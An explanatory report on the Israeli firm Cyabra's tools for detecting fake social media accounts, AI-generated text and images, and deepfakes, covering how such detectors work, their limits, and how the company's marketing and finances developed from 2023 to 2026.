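# Cyabra's tools for detecting AI-generated text, images and deepfakes

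## What is Cyabra, and what does its free tool botbusters.ai do?

Cyabra is an Israeli software company that looks for fake accounts, coordinated manipulation and AI-generated material on social media. Its main product is an online analysis platform, which it sells to governments and businesses. In August 2023 it launched botbusters.ai, a free website where anyone could submit text, an image or a social media profile and get an estimate of how likely it was to be fake. In July 2025 it added a detector for paying customers that looks for deepfakes, meaning AI-made images and videos of real people.

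Most public information about these products originates with Cyabra itself. Press coverage relies on the company's announcements and on interviews with its chief executive. Filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission also come from the company. They carry more weight than an advertisement, but the commission does not check them for truth or completeness.

### The company and its customers

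Dan Brahmy, Yossef Daar and Ido Shraga founded Cyabra and still run it. Brahmy, the chief executive, had been a strategy consultant at Deloitte Digital. Daar, the head of product, had held managerial posts in Israeli Military Intelligence, and Shraga, the head of technology, had been a cyber engineer in the Israeli army. These details come from Cyabra's *Prospectus* (2026), an investor document filed in March 2026 as the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The *Prospectus* gives 13 July 2017 as the date Cyabra was formed, while NoCamels, an Israeli technology news site, gives 2018. The filing is more reliable for the legal date. The later year may be when Cyabra started doing business, though no source explains the difference.

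The paid platform collects public posts and profiles from social networks and news sites. Cyabra's algorithms sort the accounts into real and fake, look for AI-generated text and images, and track the mood of a conversation and the storylines spreading through it. A company facing a boycott might use it to find out how many of the accounts criticizing it belong to real people. Cyabra has published many such analyses, including posts on fake profiles in the Amazon boycott, the dispute over Cracker Barrel's new logo and the Philippine elections.

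According to the prospectus, Cyabra's customers include defence and foreign ministries, intelligence services, police forces and companies worried about their reputations. NoCamels named two government clients: the US State Department, for which Cyabra tracked foreign interference in elections, and the government of Taiwan, which wanted help against vaccine disinformation during the COVID pandemic. Most customers subscribe for between several months and three years and use the platform through a website. Some, especially government agencies, prefer to install it on their own servers under a two- or three-year licence. Others pay Cyabra's staff to write them a report instead of using the software themselves.

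Cyabra is a small business, with 53 full-time and two part-time employees in December 2025. Its revenue that year was $5.7 million, less than it spent on research and development, and it lost $12.8 million.

### The basic terms

Generative AI (GenAI) is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually from a written request. A "deepfake" is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and Cyabra uses the word in much the same way. A photorealistic portrait of somebody who does not exist is therefore AI-generated but not a deepfake. Such portraits are common on fake accounts, partly because a reverse image search will find a stolen photograph but not a newly generated face, as Cyabra's *Just How Easy Is It to Create a Fake Profile?* explains.

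A fake profile is a social media account that hides who runs it. Often a program runs it, which makes it a bot, but a person can also run it. Cyabra's 2023 blog post *GenAI* describes operators who run some accounts by hand, particularly at the start of a campaign, when they want close control of the message. Specialists use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour when accounts work together while hiding their identities or their connection to each other.

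A detector is a program that estimates whether an item is AI-generated or an account is fake. Many detectors give a numerical confidence score with their verdict. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against known cases and found, for example, that about 80% of the items scoring 80% are AI-generated. Some image and video detectors also produce a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that contributed to the verdict.

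To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a teacher has 200 essays, 20 written by AI and 180 by pupils. She runs them all through a detector, which flags 18 of the AI essays and 9 of the pupils' essays.

- The detection rate, the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, is 9 out of 180, or 5%.
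- The base rate, the share of all the essays that really are AI-generated, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. It describes the pile of essays and would be the same whichever detector the teacher chose.

A developer can usually raise a detector's detection rate by lowering its threshold for flagging, but it will then flag more honest work too. The host of Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* told Brian Jabarian, a researcher who has compared such detectors, that it is hard to have both a high detection rate and few false flags.

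### Using botbusters.ai

Cyabra's *Fighting AI With AI*, the post that announced botbusters.ai, promotes the tool mainly for the convenience of checking texts, images and profiles on one free site. NoCamels reported that machine learning algorithms examined each submitted item against hundreds of parameters (about 800, according to FOX Business' *New tool from Cyabra uses AI to crack down on bots*), and that in less than a minute the site gave a percentage estimate of how fake the item was.

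Neither Cyabra's announcement nor the launch coverage explains what that percentage means. A result of 70% for an essay could mean that there is a 70% chance AI wrote it, that AI wrote roughly 70% of its sentences, or that it scored 70 on some internal scale. The paid platform's output for accounts is easier to interpret, at least in form. The prospectus describes a label of authentic or fake, with a confidence score.

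The descriptions of the tool also leave it unclear what it detects in profiles. Brahmy told FOX Business that it would let people measure whether texts, pictures and profiles were "human-led" or "computer-led". That distinction suits texts and pictures better than profiles, because a person can run a fake account and a program can run an honest one, such as a feed of weather alerts. Cyabra promised in its announcement to detect "fake profiles", while NoCamels wrote of AI-generated profiles. A visitor who got a high score for an account could not have told from these descriptions whether the site had found a bot, an impostor or both.

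NoCamels suggested using the tool to unmask a catfisher, someone who befriends or courts people online under an invented identity, or to check whether a child had written a homework assignment unaided. Neither use appears in Cyabra's announcement, which focuses on people who build networks of bots to spread false news and steer public conversation, and who use GenAI to do it faster. Brahmy offered the tool to both corporations and ordinary people.

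A checker of this kind seems better suited to detecting catfishers than bot networks. A single suspicious account can be worth checking, but detecting coordination requires comparing many accounts to see which ones post the same thing, when they post it, and who reposts whom. Cyabra's paid platform does this kind of analysis, but nothing in the launch material suggests that botbusters.ai did.

Cyabra ended the announcement with links to one AI-generated text and one AI-generated image for readers to try. These samples could show only that the site was able to detect AI material. To estimate even roughly how often it wrongly flagged human work as AI-generated, a visitor would have had to submit many texts and photographs known to be made by people.

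### When it launched

The announcement's wording suggests that it was written in spring 2023, but Cyabra's website dates it to 21 August 2023. The announcement says that in "the last few weeks" news sites were publishing hundreds of AI-generated articles a day, including a false report of President Biden's death. The August date appears in a list of related posts below one copy of Cyabra's *Fighting AI With AI*, where Rotem Baruchin is named as the announcement's author.

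Other evidence suggests the August date is sound. FOX Business's launch report describes Twitter as "now known as X", a name it took only in July 2023. The announcement does not appear in Cyabra's blog archive for roughly spring to July 2023. The tool was already out when the *GenAI* post was written, almost a year after ChatGPT's public release and so in about autumn 2023. Cyabra may have drafted the text in spring and held it back until the site was ready, but this is a guess.

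### What became of it

When botbusters.ai launched, FOX Business reported that video detection was "in the works", but no public evidence shows that it was ever added to the free tool. Cyabra's *GenAI* post still described botbusters.ai as a detector of AI-generated text and images and of fake profiles. In July 2025 the company announced a video detector, which belongs to its paid platform. MarTech Series' *Cyabra Launches AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Tool to Expose Media Manipulation* presents it as a product for brands and governments.

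It is also unclear whether botbusters.ai still works in late 2026. In December 2026 the announcement was still online, and Cyabra's *Fighting AI With AI* still ended with an invitation to try the tool, but this is weak evidence because companies seldom take down old blog posts. The banner at the top of the page, which advertises a Gartner report from June 2026, is also weak evidence of upkeep because it appears on other pages of the site.

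Cyabra may have stopped promoting botbusters.ai, and may have closed it, but the evidence is thin. The company's site index from early 2026 lists Deepfake Detection, Authenticity Analysis, Impersonation Detection and several other paid products, but not botbusters.ai. The free tool had its own web address, so its absence from an index of the main site does not prove that it closed. *Just How Easy Is It to Create a Fake Profile?*, an undated Cyabra article, directs readers to the paid platform and does not mention the free tool, although checking for fake profiles was one of its uses.

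### Cyabra's detection tools

The paid platform now covers everything botbusters.ai offered, plus video. Cyabra says on a current product page, *Detect AI-Generated Content Before It Distorts Public Perception*, that it can find posts sharing AI-generated text, images or video, and that its models cover more than 70 languages. The deepfake detector uses one model, PixelProof, for images and another, MotionProof, for video. It returns confidence scores and heatmaps, according to TechIntelPro's *Cyabra Unveils AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Tool* (2025).

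Cyabra gives no launch date for its account checks, but they go back at least to 2022, when Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, enlisted the company to assess how many Twitter accounts were bots or spam.

| Tool | Date | What it examines | What it returns | Free or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks on the platform | In use by 2022 | Social media accounts | Authentic-or-fake verdict with a confidence score | Paid |
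| botbusters.ai | August 2023 | A text, an image or a profile | Percentage estimate of how fake the item is | Free at launch; present status unknown |
| AI-content detection on the platform | No published launch date | Posts with text, images or video | Posts that share AI-generated material | Paid |
| Deepfake detector (PixelProof and MotionProof) | July 2025 | Images and video | Confidence score and heatmap | Paid |

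## How do the detectors reach a verdict?

Cyabra has published only a broad outline of how its detectors work. It said in its prospectus that it has no patented products and protects its technology partly through trade secrets. A patent would have required the company to describe its method publicly.

According to the prospectus, the platform relies mainly on classification models, which sort items into categories fixed in advance, such as authentic and fake. Cyabra contrasts them with generative models, which can invent plausible falsehoods, and concludes that its models do not "hallucinate". A classifier cannot make up a story about an account, but it can still put the account in the wrong category. Cyabra gives the example of a model that sorts objects into fruit and vegetables. Such a model might give a picture of a shoe a low score, as the company suggests, but it might also label the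 shoe a vegetable with a high score.

### Text

Cyabra has disclosed the least about how it detects AI-generated text. When botbusters.ai launched, NoCamels reported that the company constantly trained the algorithm to recognize distinctive patterns of writing style. Cyabra's current page about AI-generated content lists linguistic structure, stylistic markers, behavioural timing and distribution patterns. Timing and distribution describe how an account behaves and how a post spreads, so the platform can use them when it scans a conversation, but they don't help with an essay pasted into a website.

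Text detectors in general take two approaches, often together. One is to train a classifier: developers collect many texts by people and many by language models, label each one, and let a program adjust itself until it puts most of them in the right group. The program may read the words directly or work from measurements of style. *How do AI detectors work*, an explainer from the software company Adobe, gives average sentence length as an example. What the classifier learns depends on the texts collected. If they were news articles and student essays, its training included few, if any, fifteen-word posts full of hashtags and spelling mistakes.

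The other approach measures how predictable the words are. A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, and it tends to pick likely ones. A detector can run a finished text through a language model and note the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

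perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gave four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity would be about 2.8, roughly as if it had chosen each word from three equally likely candidates. A writer with more unusual habits might choose words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, which gives a perplexity of about 14. Detectors of this kind treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measure burstiness, the variation in rhythm from mixing long and short sentences. Adobe says AI text has less of this variation.

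Neither measure identifies an author. A tenancy agreement is highly predictable even when a lawyer wrote it, and a chatbot can produce odd words and uneven sentences if asked. Short posts are especially hard to judge because twenty words give the detector very little to average.

Cyabra has not said which approach it uses. Its references to writing style suggest a trained classifier, but it could also be measuring perplexity, since a classifier can take that as an input.

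### Images

Cyabra's image model, PixelProof, uses "spatio-frequency analysis" to find pixel inconsistencies that people cannot see, according to the launch release carried by MarTech Series. The company has not said which calculations PixelProof performs or which images it was trained on. The phrase fits a well-known family of methods, in which "spatial" refers to position in the picture and "frequency" to how rapidly brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

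A digital image is a grid of numbers, and frequency analysis separates it into coarse and fine detail. Broad shapes and gradual shading are coarse, or low-frequency. Edges, skin texture and graininess are fine, or high-frequency. Detectors commonly make the separation with a Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of waves of different widths, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the idea. Here are two rows of six pixels from two pictures of a grey wall, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

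- Row A: 101, 103, 104, 100, 102, 102
- Row B: 100, 104, 100, 104, 100, 104

If the pixels are grouped in pairs, every pair in both rows averages 102, so the coarse picture is the same and a viewer would see plain grey in both. The fine detail is half the difference within each pair. Row A gives 1, −2 and 0, which looks like the random noise of a camera sensor. Row B gives 2, 2 and 2. Its pattern repeats every two pixels, and a Fourier transform would turn that repetition into a single strong peak.

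Image generators tend to leave repetition like this because many first produce a small or compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it in steps, often doubling the width and height each time. At each step the program calculates the added pixels from their neighbours, using the same rule across the whole picture, so any slight unevenness in the rule recurs at regular intervals, such as every two, four or eight pixels. Training reduces the pattern but may not remove it.

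Cameras leave regular traces too. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software calculates the others. JPEG compression then processes the picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels. A detector therefore has to learn from examples which patterns come from generators and which come from ordinary photography.

Researchers often combine frequency measurements with the ordinary image. In *Enhanced Deep Learning DeepFake Detection Integrating Handcrafted Features* (2025), Hinke-Navarro, Nieto-Hidalgo and colleagues gave a detector both, aiming to make it work better across different collections of fakes. The method in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection with Spatial-Frequency Fusion* (2025) also uses both, and includes a step that protects edges and structure when the network shrinks the image. Social networks also often shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, which can erase the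 traces a detector needs or add new ones.

Cyabra's product page, *Deepfake Detection*, claims that the company's approach generalizes to new styles of deepfake, but offers no evidence. The claim is plausible for new generators that enlarge pictures in much the same way as old ones, but a different design may leave a different trace. Diffusion models, for example, have overtaken the generative adversarial networks (GANs) behind the first popular face generators, according to DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025).

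### Video

The video model, MotionProof, uses what Cyabra calls "spatio-temporal analysis", which examines both what each frame contains and how the picture changes from frame to frame. On the same product page, Cyabra says the model looks for faults in lip movement, blinking and head motion.

These faults are hard to find in a still image. Parted lips in a single frame are normal unless the speaker is pronouncing a "b", "p" or "m", which requires closed lips. Open eyes in one frame are also normal, but a speaker who talks for a minute without blinking is unusual. Head motion can go wrong when a program redraws the face separately for every frame. If the program places it a pixel or two off each time, the face trembles slightly against the hair and neck.

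Cyabra mentions lip-sync errors but does not say whether MotionProof processes sound, which a detector needs to compare lip movements with speech. A model that used only the video frames could still detect unnatural mouth movements.

Specific clues can also go out of date. Some early deepfake programs produced faces that rarely blinked because they learned mainly from photographs of people with their eyes open. Later programs corrected this. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection with Spatial-Frequency Fusion* describes how detection also shifted, from looking for specific physical signs such as unnatural facial movements to training neural networks that find complex patterns for themselves.

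One recent method tracks how each pixel's brightness changes over time. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a speaker's jaw has brightness values of 120, 121, 121 and 122 over four frames of a genuine video, as the head slowly turns. In a fake, the values might be 120, 126, 119 and 127. Each frame could look fine on its own, but a Fourier transform along the time axis would separate the slow drift from the rapid flicker. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) applies this transform to every pixel and argues that earlier detectors missed such flicker because they analysed the frequencies within each frame and then just stacked the results.

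Another method, *DYMAPIA*, combines frequency and texture measurements with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Cyabra has published nothing that shows whether MotionProof resembles either method.

### Heatmaps and confidence scores

Cyabra has not explained how PixelProof and MotionProof produce their heatmaps. One common technique is to cover a small patch of the image, run the detector again and record how much the score changes. If covering the mouth lowers the score from 90 to 55, while covering a patch of wall lowers it only to 89, the heatmap shows the mouth in a hot colour and the wall in a cool one. Other techniques use the detector's internal calculations to estimate how much each part of the image affects the score.

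A heatmap made this way does not prove that anyone altered the parts it marks. A detector that wrongly flags a genuine photograph can produce an equally vivid heatmap, perhaps centred on heavy compression or on skin smoothed by a phone's beauty filter. A coloured patch over a mouth may show where the model found something, but the user still has to work out why, although Cyabra promises that its heatmaps show "exactly where and why" content appears manipulated. If a generator made the entire picture, the heatmap can also mislead about where the manipulation is, because the cool areas are artificial too.

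Heatmaps are still useful. If the hot area in a suspect video covers a politician's mouth, an investigator knows which seconds to replay and what to compare with the original broadcast. If it covers a television channel's logo, the investigator has reason to doubt the verdict.

Cyabra has not published any check of its confidence scores against known cases, so users cannot read them as probabilities. It also does not say how MotionProof, when it analyzes a video, combines its findings on separate frames into one score. The method can make a large difference. If a detector scored three faked seconds of a one-minute clip at 95 and the rest at 5, the clip would score 9.5 if the detector averaged the values and 95 if it reported the highest.

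### Profiles

The company has said more about how it judges accounts. In 2023 Cyabra told FOX Business that it used "semi-supervised machine learning" and that botbusters.ai had about 800 machine-learning parameters. Cyabra's marketing chief, Rafi Mendelsohn, had mentioned five or six hundred behavioural parameters earlier that year in NoCamels' *Using AI to fight social media lies, fake accounts and bots*. In its prospectus, the company says only "hundreds". The figure of 800 may include the checks on text and images, or Cyabra may have added parameters between the two 2023 statements.

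Mendelsohn used "parameters" to mean the facts about an account that Cyabra feeds into its algorithm. In machine learning, the word usually means numbers that a model learns during training, and even *DYMAPIA*, which its developers present as very small, has nearly 14,000 of those. Mendelsohn's example was an account that posts in 23 of the 24 hours of a day, which he called "a bit of a red flag". Other parameters cover the accounts that a profile follows and engages with, and those that follow and engage with it. Cyabra has also pointed to profiles that follow many people but have few followers.

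Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A newsroom working in shifts may post around the clock, and a newcomer to a network may follow hundreds of people before anyone follows back. Polarizing content is an even weaker sign, because many real people post about little except the politicians they hate, though Cyabra's *How to spot fake social media profile* calls it perhaps the biggest giveaway of a bot. Using hundreds of parameters helps because a classifier can give each a modest weight and flag an account only when many of them suggest it is fake.

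Semi-supervised learning reduces the amount of data people have to label. In one version, self-training, people first label a few thousand accounts as real or fake, and a model learns from them. The model then classifies a much larger set of unlabelled accounts. Its most confident classifications become new labels, and it trains again on the enlarged set. If some of those labels are wrong, the model learns from them and can make more mistakes in later rounds. In *Detecting Fake Accounts on TikTok*, Heydari (2025) adapted a self-training method developed for Twitter. Cyabra has not said which version of semi-supervised learning it uses.

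To check its models, Cyabra has analysts label a sample of data from its platform, following detailed instructions. It then compares the models' answers with this labeled sample, which it calls a "golden dataset". It measures recall, which is another name for the detection rate, and precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake. It also uses the F1 score, which combines the two. The teacher who flagged 27 essays, 18 of them by AI, had a recall of 90%, a precision of 67% and an F1 score of 77%.

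The analysts' labels are judgements, since outsiders can seldom confirm who runs an account. A high score would show that the model's answers match the labels of Cyabra's analysts, including the wrong ones. The company says it keeps training a model when its answers differ from the dataset. Unless Cyabra then tests the model on fresh examples, the scores will probably overstate its performance on new accounts.

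The platform shows users reasons along with the verdict. Cyabra's *Authenticity & Behavior Analysis* gives "Non-Human Behavior", "Spam Indicators" and "Low Quality Profile" as examples. These reasons are broad, and "Low Quality Profile" could easily apply to a genuine account that its owner has neglected.

An AI-made profile picture is only one of these signals, but it deserves attention. In *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) assembled 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN-made faces and showed that they spread scams and spam and amplified coordinated messages. The researchers found the accounts partly by eye position, which is nearly the same in all such faces. But a real person may use an AI portrait for privacy or vanity, and a fake account may use a stolen photograph, a cartoon or a picture of a dog.

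Detecting AI-written text in a post does not show whether the account is genuine. A genuine user may ask a chatbot to translate a comment or tidy its grammar, and a troll may type every word by hand. Checks on text and images establish how someone made a post, while checks on the account try to establish whether its owner is genuine.

### Combining the signals

NoCamels reported one of Cyabra's examples of coordination from 2022, a cluster of 50 or 60 Twitter accounts that posed as Polish, posted against Ukraine in Polish and amplified one another. A single Polish account criticizing Ukraine would not have stood out. Cyabra believed the cluster originated in Russia.

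To find such groups, Cyabra looks for similar creation dates and posting patterns, and for shared links, according to its *Coordination & Amplification Analysis*. The platform draws the connected accounts as clusters and picks out the best-connected profiles in each. Until 2026, a trained analyst had to interpret the clusters.

In July 2026 the company launched Coordinated Activity Detection, an AI agent meant to do that job. As Cyabra (2026) described it in the launch release, the agent works through these steps for each scan, meaning each body of posts and accounts that the platform has collected:

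1. It sets a starting level of suspicion from the account checks.
2. It finds the periods when activity peaked.
3. It screens every cluster for a concentration of inauthentic behaviour.
4. It examines posting times, content and profiles for signs of manipulation or coordination.
5. If the evidence justifies going further, it traces which storylines the accounts are pushing, who introduced them and how they are spreading.

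Cyabra's blog post about the agent, *Introducing*, lists eight signals behind the verdict. The innocent causes in the table are illustrations and do not come from Cyabra.

| Signal | What the agent looks for | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Profile concentration | A large share of inauthentic accounts | The account checks have misjudged real users |
| Synchronized posting | Many accounts posting at nearly the same time | A goal in a football match |
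| Shared content | Identical or nearly identical wording | A charity's suggested text |
| Aligned narratives | Many accounts making the same claim | A widely held opinion |
| Hashtag deployment | The same hashtags at the same time | An openly organized protest |
| Amplification behaviour | Accounts systematically boosting the same prominent posts | A singer's fan club |
| Geographic clustering | Inauthentic accounts concentrated in one place | The account checks do worse on users in one region |
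| Cross-platform coordination | The same activity on several networks at once | A company posting its news everywhere |

The signals are not independent, because profile concentration, geographic clustering and the starting level of suspicion all rest on the earlier verdicts about individual accounts. If the account checks wrongly mark a group of enthusiastic fans as fake, the error enters the calculation several times. Synchronized posts and shared hashtags can reveal coordination but not concealment, so the agent depends heavily on the account checks for evidence that the participants are hiding something. The error therefore also affects the kind of finding the agent reaches.

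The eight signals do not include AI-generated text, images or video. In its 2025 launch post for the deepfake detector, Cyabra described a platform that combines deepfake detection with checks on accounts and storylines. The results may well appear together for the same scan, but neither description of the agent shows that a deepfake verdict changes the verdict on coordination.

The agent returns one of four verdicts: Confirmed Coordination, Likely Coordination, Insufficient Evidence or No Coordination Detected. But Cyabra promises "a clear yes-or-no verdict" in a question-and-answer section. The four verdicts are more informative because they let the agent leave a case undecided. Cyabra has not published how much evidence separates "likely" from "confirmed".

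The verdict comes with a confidence score and a downloadable report, usually in under 30 seconds. The report covers the peaks of activity, the main topics and storylines, and the key profiles. Cyabra also says that the agent shows its findings as it works and ties every signal to the data that triggered it. This suggests that a generative language model writes the explanations, though the company does not say so. If it does, the prospectus's assurance that classifiers do not hallucinate would not cover them, and a careful user would compare the report's statements with the posts it points to. The user could fairly easily check a claim that forty accounts posted the same sentence within ten minutes, but would find it much harder to check whether those accounts were fake.

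## How has Cyabra marketed AI detection since 2023?

Cyabra first offered AI detection to the public as a free service. Since 2024 it has promoted it to governments and large companies as part of a broader platform. In 2026 its marketing has focused more on who is behind a campaign than on whether AI made the content.

### 2023: fighting AI with AI

Cyabra marketed botbusters.ai with the slogan "Fighting AI With AI". It argued that software that creates a problem can also solve it, just as cars led to car safety and the internet led to cybersecurity. The comparison is loose because a detector may stop working when somebody builds a better image generator, whereas a seat belt still works in a faster car.

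Brahmy told FOX Business that Cyabra wanted to be "the watchdog for what's happening out there". The company's free tool, botbusters.ai, also helped to advertise its paid platform. In its autumn 2023 post on generative AI, Cyabra recommended the free tool to the public, then urged companies and governments to monitor social media with "advanced tools" and invited readers to get in touch.

The same post divided disinformation into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme Cyabra still uses. The company said generative AI helped with all three by supplying faces and names for invented people, letting bots hold natural conversations, and producing text and pictures in bulk. Cyabra therefore treated AI-made content as only part of the problem, even in the year it released its public AI checker.

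### 2024: a merger and a new self-description

On 23 July 2024 Cyabra announced that it would merge with Trailblazer Merger Corporation I, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own, set up to take a private company public by merging with it. The deal valued Cyabra at $70 million.

In the formal announcement, Cyabra (2024) presented itself mainly as a company that catches bots. It mentioned generative AI as a tool used by people spreading disinformation, but did not claim to detect AI-generated content. Brahmy made that claim the same day in a livelier post, *Why Cyabra is Going Public*, writing that Cyabra uncovers "fake profiles, harmful narratives, and GenAI content". The company kept describing itself with this phrase well into 2025.

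The two texts also differed on the size of the market. Both cited the research firm Gartner on how much businesses would spend to fight disinformation by 2028. The announcement's figure was more than $30 billion a year, or 10% of marketing and cybersecurity budgets, while Brahmy's was more than $500 billion, or 50%. The figures may come from different Gartner forecasts. Cyabra used the larger one again in February 2026 and the smaller one on its investor page later that year.

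Meltwater, a media-monitoring company with 27,000 customers, announced a partnership with Cyabra in October 2024 (Meltwater, 2024). It repeated the phrase about profiles, narratives and GenAI content, and customers of both companies would receive real-time alerts about emerging threats. But the fuller description of Cyabra's software mentioned only "fake accounts and false narratives", so AI detection was probably not the main attraction for Meltwater.

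### 2025: deepfake detection for brands and governments

Cyabra again focused its marketing on AI detection when it released PixelProof and MotionProof. *Cyabra launches AI-powered deepfake detection tool* (2025) dates the release to 17 July 2025. Cyabra named brands and governments as the customers. As a warning, it cited a fraud reported in February 2024, in which a finance worker at a multinational company in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a Zoom meeting where the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes.

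The case shows how much a deepfake can cost, but it is an odd example for advertising this product. The fraud took place on a private call, whereas Cyabra's platform collects public posts, and the launch release carried by MarTech Series contains no claim that the detector can screen live meetings. Cyabra's other examples suit the product better, including the fake video of President Zelenskyy surrendering to Russia and the danger of fake remarks attributed to a company's executives.

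Cyabra's main argument for selling the detector as part of a platform was that deepfakes usually spread through networks of fake accounts. According to Cyabra's launch post, the most damaging deepfakes belong to planned campaigns that also use bots, hijacked hashtags and false stories. A customer who deals only with a deepfake video leaves the network free to keep spreading it.

This makes sense. Suppose a company finds a fake video of its chief executive. If forty fake accounts are passing it among themselves, a public denial might bring the video more viewers than it would otherwise get. If thousands of real customers are sharing it, the company probably has to respond quickly. A detector that examines only the video would give the same result in both cases.

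But Cyabra gave no figures for how often deepfakes spread this way. Its business is finding coordinated campaigns, so the deepfakes it finds are likely to be part of them. The Hong Kong fraudsters did not need a bot network to deceive one employee, and many people who make non-consensual explicit images, another use of deepfakes mentioned in Cyabra's launch post, do not need one either. The argument applies best to political disinformation and attacks on brands.

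Cyabra also has a commercial reason to prefer a platform. It says on its investor page that a single system with several modules lets it sell more to existing customers at little extra cost.

On 6 August 2025, Cyabra (2025) announced a Brand & Entertainment Council to advise it on disinformation. The members were Jonny Bentwood of the public relations firm Golin, Mike G of United Talent Agency, David Wander of the entertainment company Roc Nation, and Arthur Stark, a former president of the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. In the announcement, reproduced in MarTech Series as *Cyabra Launches Brand & Entertainment Council with Industry Leaders*, Cyabra warned of deepfake videos of Tom Hanks and Scarlett Johansson. It also warned of AI-generated songs that imitate real artists, although its deepfake detector does not cover songs.

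The council gave Cyabra advice and contacts, but its members were not independent reviewers. Bentwood's praise for the platform appears on the investor page, and Golin belongs to IPG, an advertising group that Cyabra names as a customer.

### 2026: "narrative intelligence"

Cyabra rebranded in February 2026, a month before its shares began trading. In *Beyond the Rebrand*, the company wrote that it was no longer "detection-first" and now provided "evidence-led analytical infrastructure". In plainer terms, it wanted to sell help with deciding what to do about a campaign, as well as with finding fakes.

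The merger closed about a year later than planned, and Cyabra began trading on Nasdaq on 27 March. Brahmy called it the first public company dedicated to combating disinformation. Its share price halved within days, leaving the company worth $35 million, according to Globes' *Cyabra tumbles following Nasdaq debut* (2026).

In May, Brahmy (2026) called Cyabra a "digital trust platform" in *Cyabra Provides Shareholder Update on Public Company Execution and Growth Priorities*. By July, the company had settled on "narrative intelligence". In a release by Cyabra (2026), Brahmy explained that ordinary social listening shows a company what people are saying about it online, while narrative intelligence also shows who is driving the conversation, how they are amplifying it and whether it is authentic.

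| Date | Occasion | Cyabra's wording | Place of AI-made content |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Launch of botbusters.ai | "AI-generated texts or images, as well as fake profiles" | Named first |
| July 2024 | Brahmy's post on going public | "fake profiles, harmful narratives, and GenAI content" | Named last of three |
| July 2025 | Launch of the deepfake detector | "real-time disinformation detection" | Main subject of the launch |
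| May 2026 | Letter to shareholders | "digital trust platform" | One of four functions to combine |
| July 2026 | Gartner announcement | "AI-powered narrative intelligence company" | Covered by "manipulated content" |

AI detection is now one of several features. The other functions in Brahmy's letter were assessing authenticity, detecting coordination and helping customers respond. Cyabra's 2026 launches included Narrative Alerts, an early-warning system for harmful stories, and the agent that judges whether accounts are coordinating. In August Cyabra (2026) announced a six-figure annual contract to protect a games company from "coordinated manipulation and inauthentic activity". The investor page mentions deepfakes in its opening lines, but none of its three case studies is about AI-made media. The studies, on Twitter, Netflix and a campaign for US intervention in Nigeria, all report the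 share of fake accounts or fake activity.

Cyabra still offers AI detection. Brahmy reported that an entertainment management firm had renewed its contract for two years and added monitoring for impersonation and AI-generated content. He gave only total revenue, which rose from $1.92 million in 2023 to $5.70 million in 2025, so the letter does not show how much came from AI detection. The service for paying customers may have changed less than the labels, since Cyabra was checking accounts before it launched botbusters.ai.

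On 4 December 2026, Salivio (2026) reported in *Cyabra appoints Joe Hayon as President in funding push* that institutional investors had agreed to provide Cyabra with up to $45 million. Cyabra will receive the money only if shareholders approve the issue of securities and the company resolves its problems with Nasdaq's listing rules. It plans to spend the money on winning more work from the US government and Fortune 500 companies, and on its AI platform, including the analysis of synthetic media. Hayon, the new president, predicted that the next major cyberattack might be a "coordinated narrative" that moves a share price or derails a deal.

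The listing problems date from June. Cyabra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed that its shares had traded below $1 for 30 business days and that its publicly held shares were worth less than the $15 million Nasdaq requires. Nasdaq gave the company until 7 December to comply. If Cyabra missed the deadline, it could still try to keep its listing by appealing or, if it met the requirements, applying to move to Nasdaq's Capital Market.

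### The award and the Gartner ranking

Cyabra often cites two forms of recognition, and neither appears to have involved testing its detectors. In April 2025 the market research firm Frost & Sullivan (2025) gave Cyabra its North American Technology Innovation Leadership Award after analysing the market for social media intelligence. The firm said it used interviews, analyses and "extensive secondary research", and did not mention running the software on known fakes. It gave the award three months before Cyabra launched PixelProof and MotionProof, but it listed deepfake monitoring among the platform's features, so it may have known of earlier or unfinished work.

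Cyabra has made the award sound more significant than Frost & Sullivan's announcement did. In its post about the award, Cyabra claimed to be in the "top 1% of global innovators", and its investor page refers to a "12-month independent evaluation". Neither figure appears in the announcement.

The Gartner ranking is an Emerging Market Quadrant, a two-by-two chart of companies in a young market. Gartner scores each company on up to eight weighted criteria, grouped into potential to disrupt the market and potential to execute, or turn that promise into results. In June 2026 it placed Cyabra among the "market shapers", the companies it considers strong on both. Gartner's *Navigate Emerging Technology Markets With Confidence* recommends the charts only as a starting point for choosing a supplier, and its description of the criteria mentions no product tests. Cyabra's release includes Gartner's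 notice that Gartner publications are opinions and do not endorse any product.

The chart is also limited to narrative intelligence startups, including Cyabra. Gartner published a separate quadrant for deepfake detection startups, and Reality Defender (2026), which specializes in deepfake detection, announced that it was a market shaper there. A buyer comparing deepfake detectors would learn more from that quadrant but would still need accuracy tests.

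### Certainty and staying "one step ahead"

Cyabra's boldest wording is on its deepfake detection page, where it promises "the forensic certainty required to make informed decisions". In the Q&A on the same page, however, it explains that the tool returns a confidence score and a heatmap. Even a high score falls short of certainty. Brahmy's phrase in the launch release, "forensic clarity", was vaguer and easier to defend.

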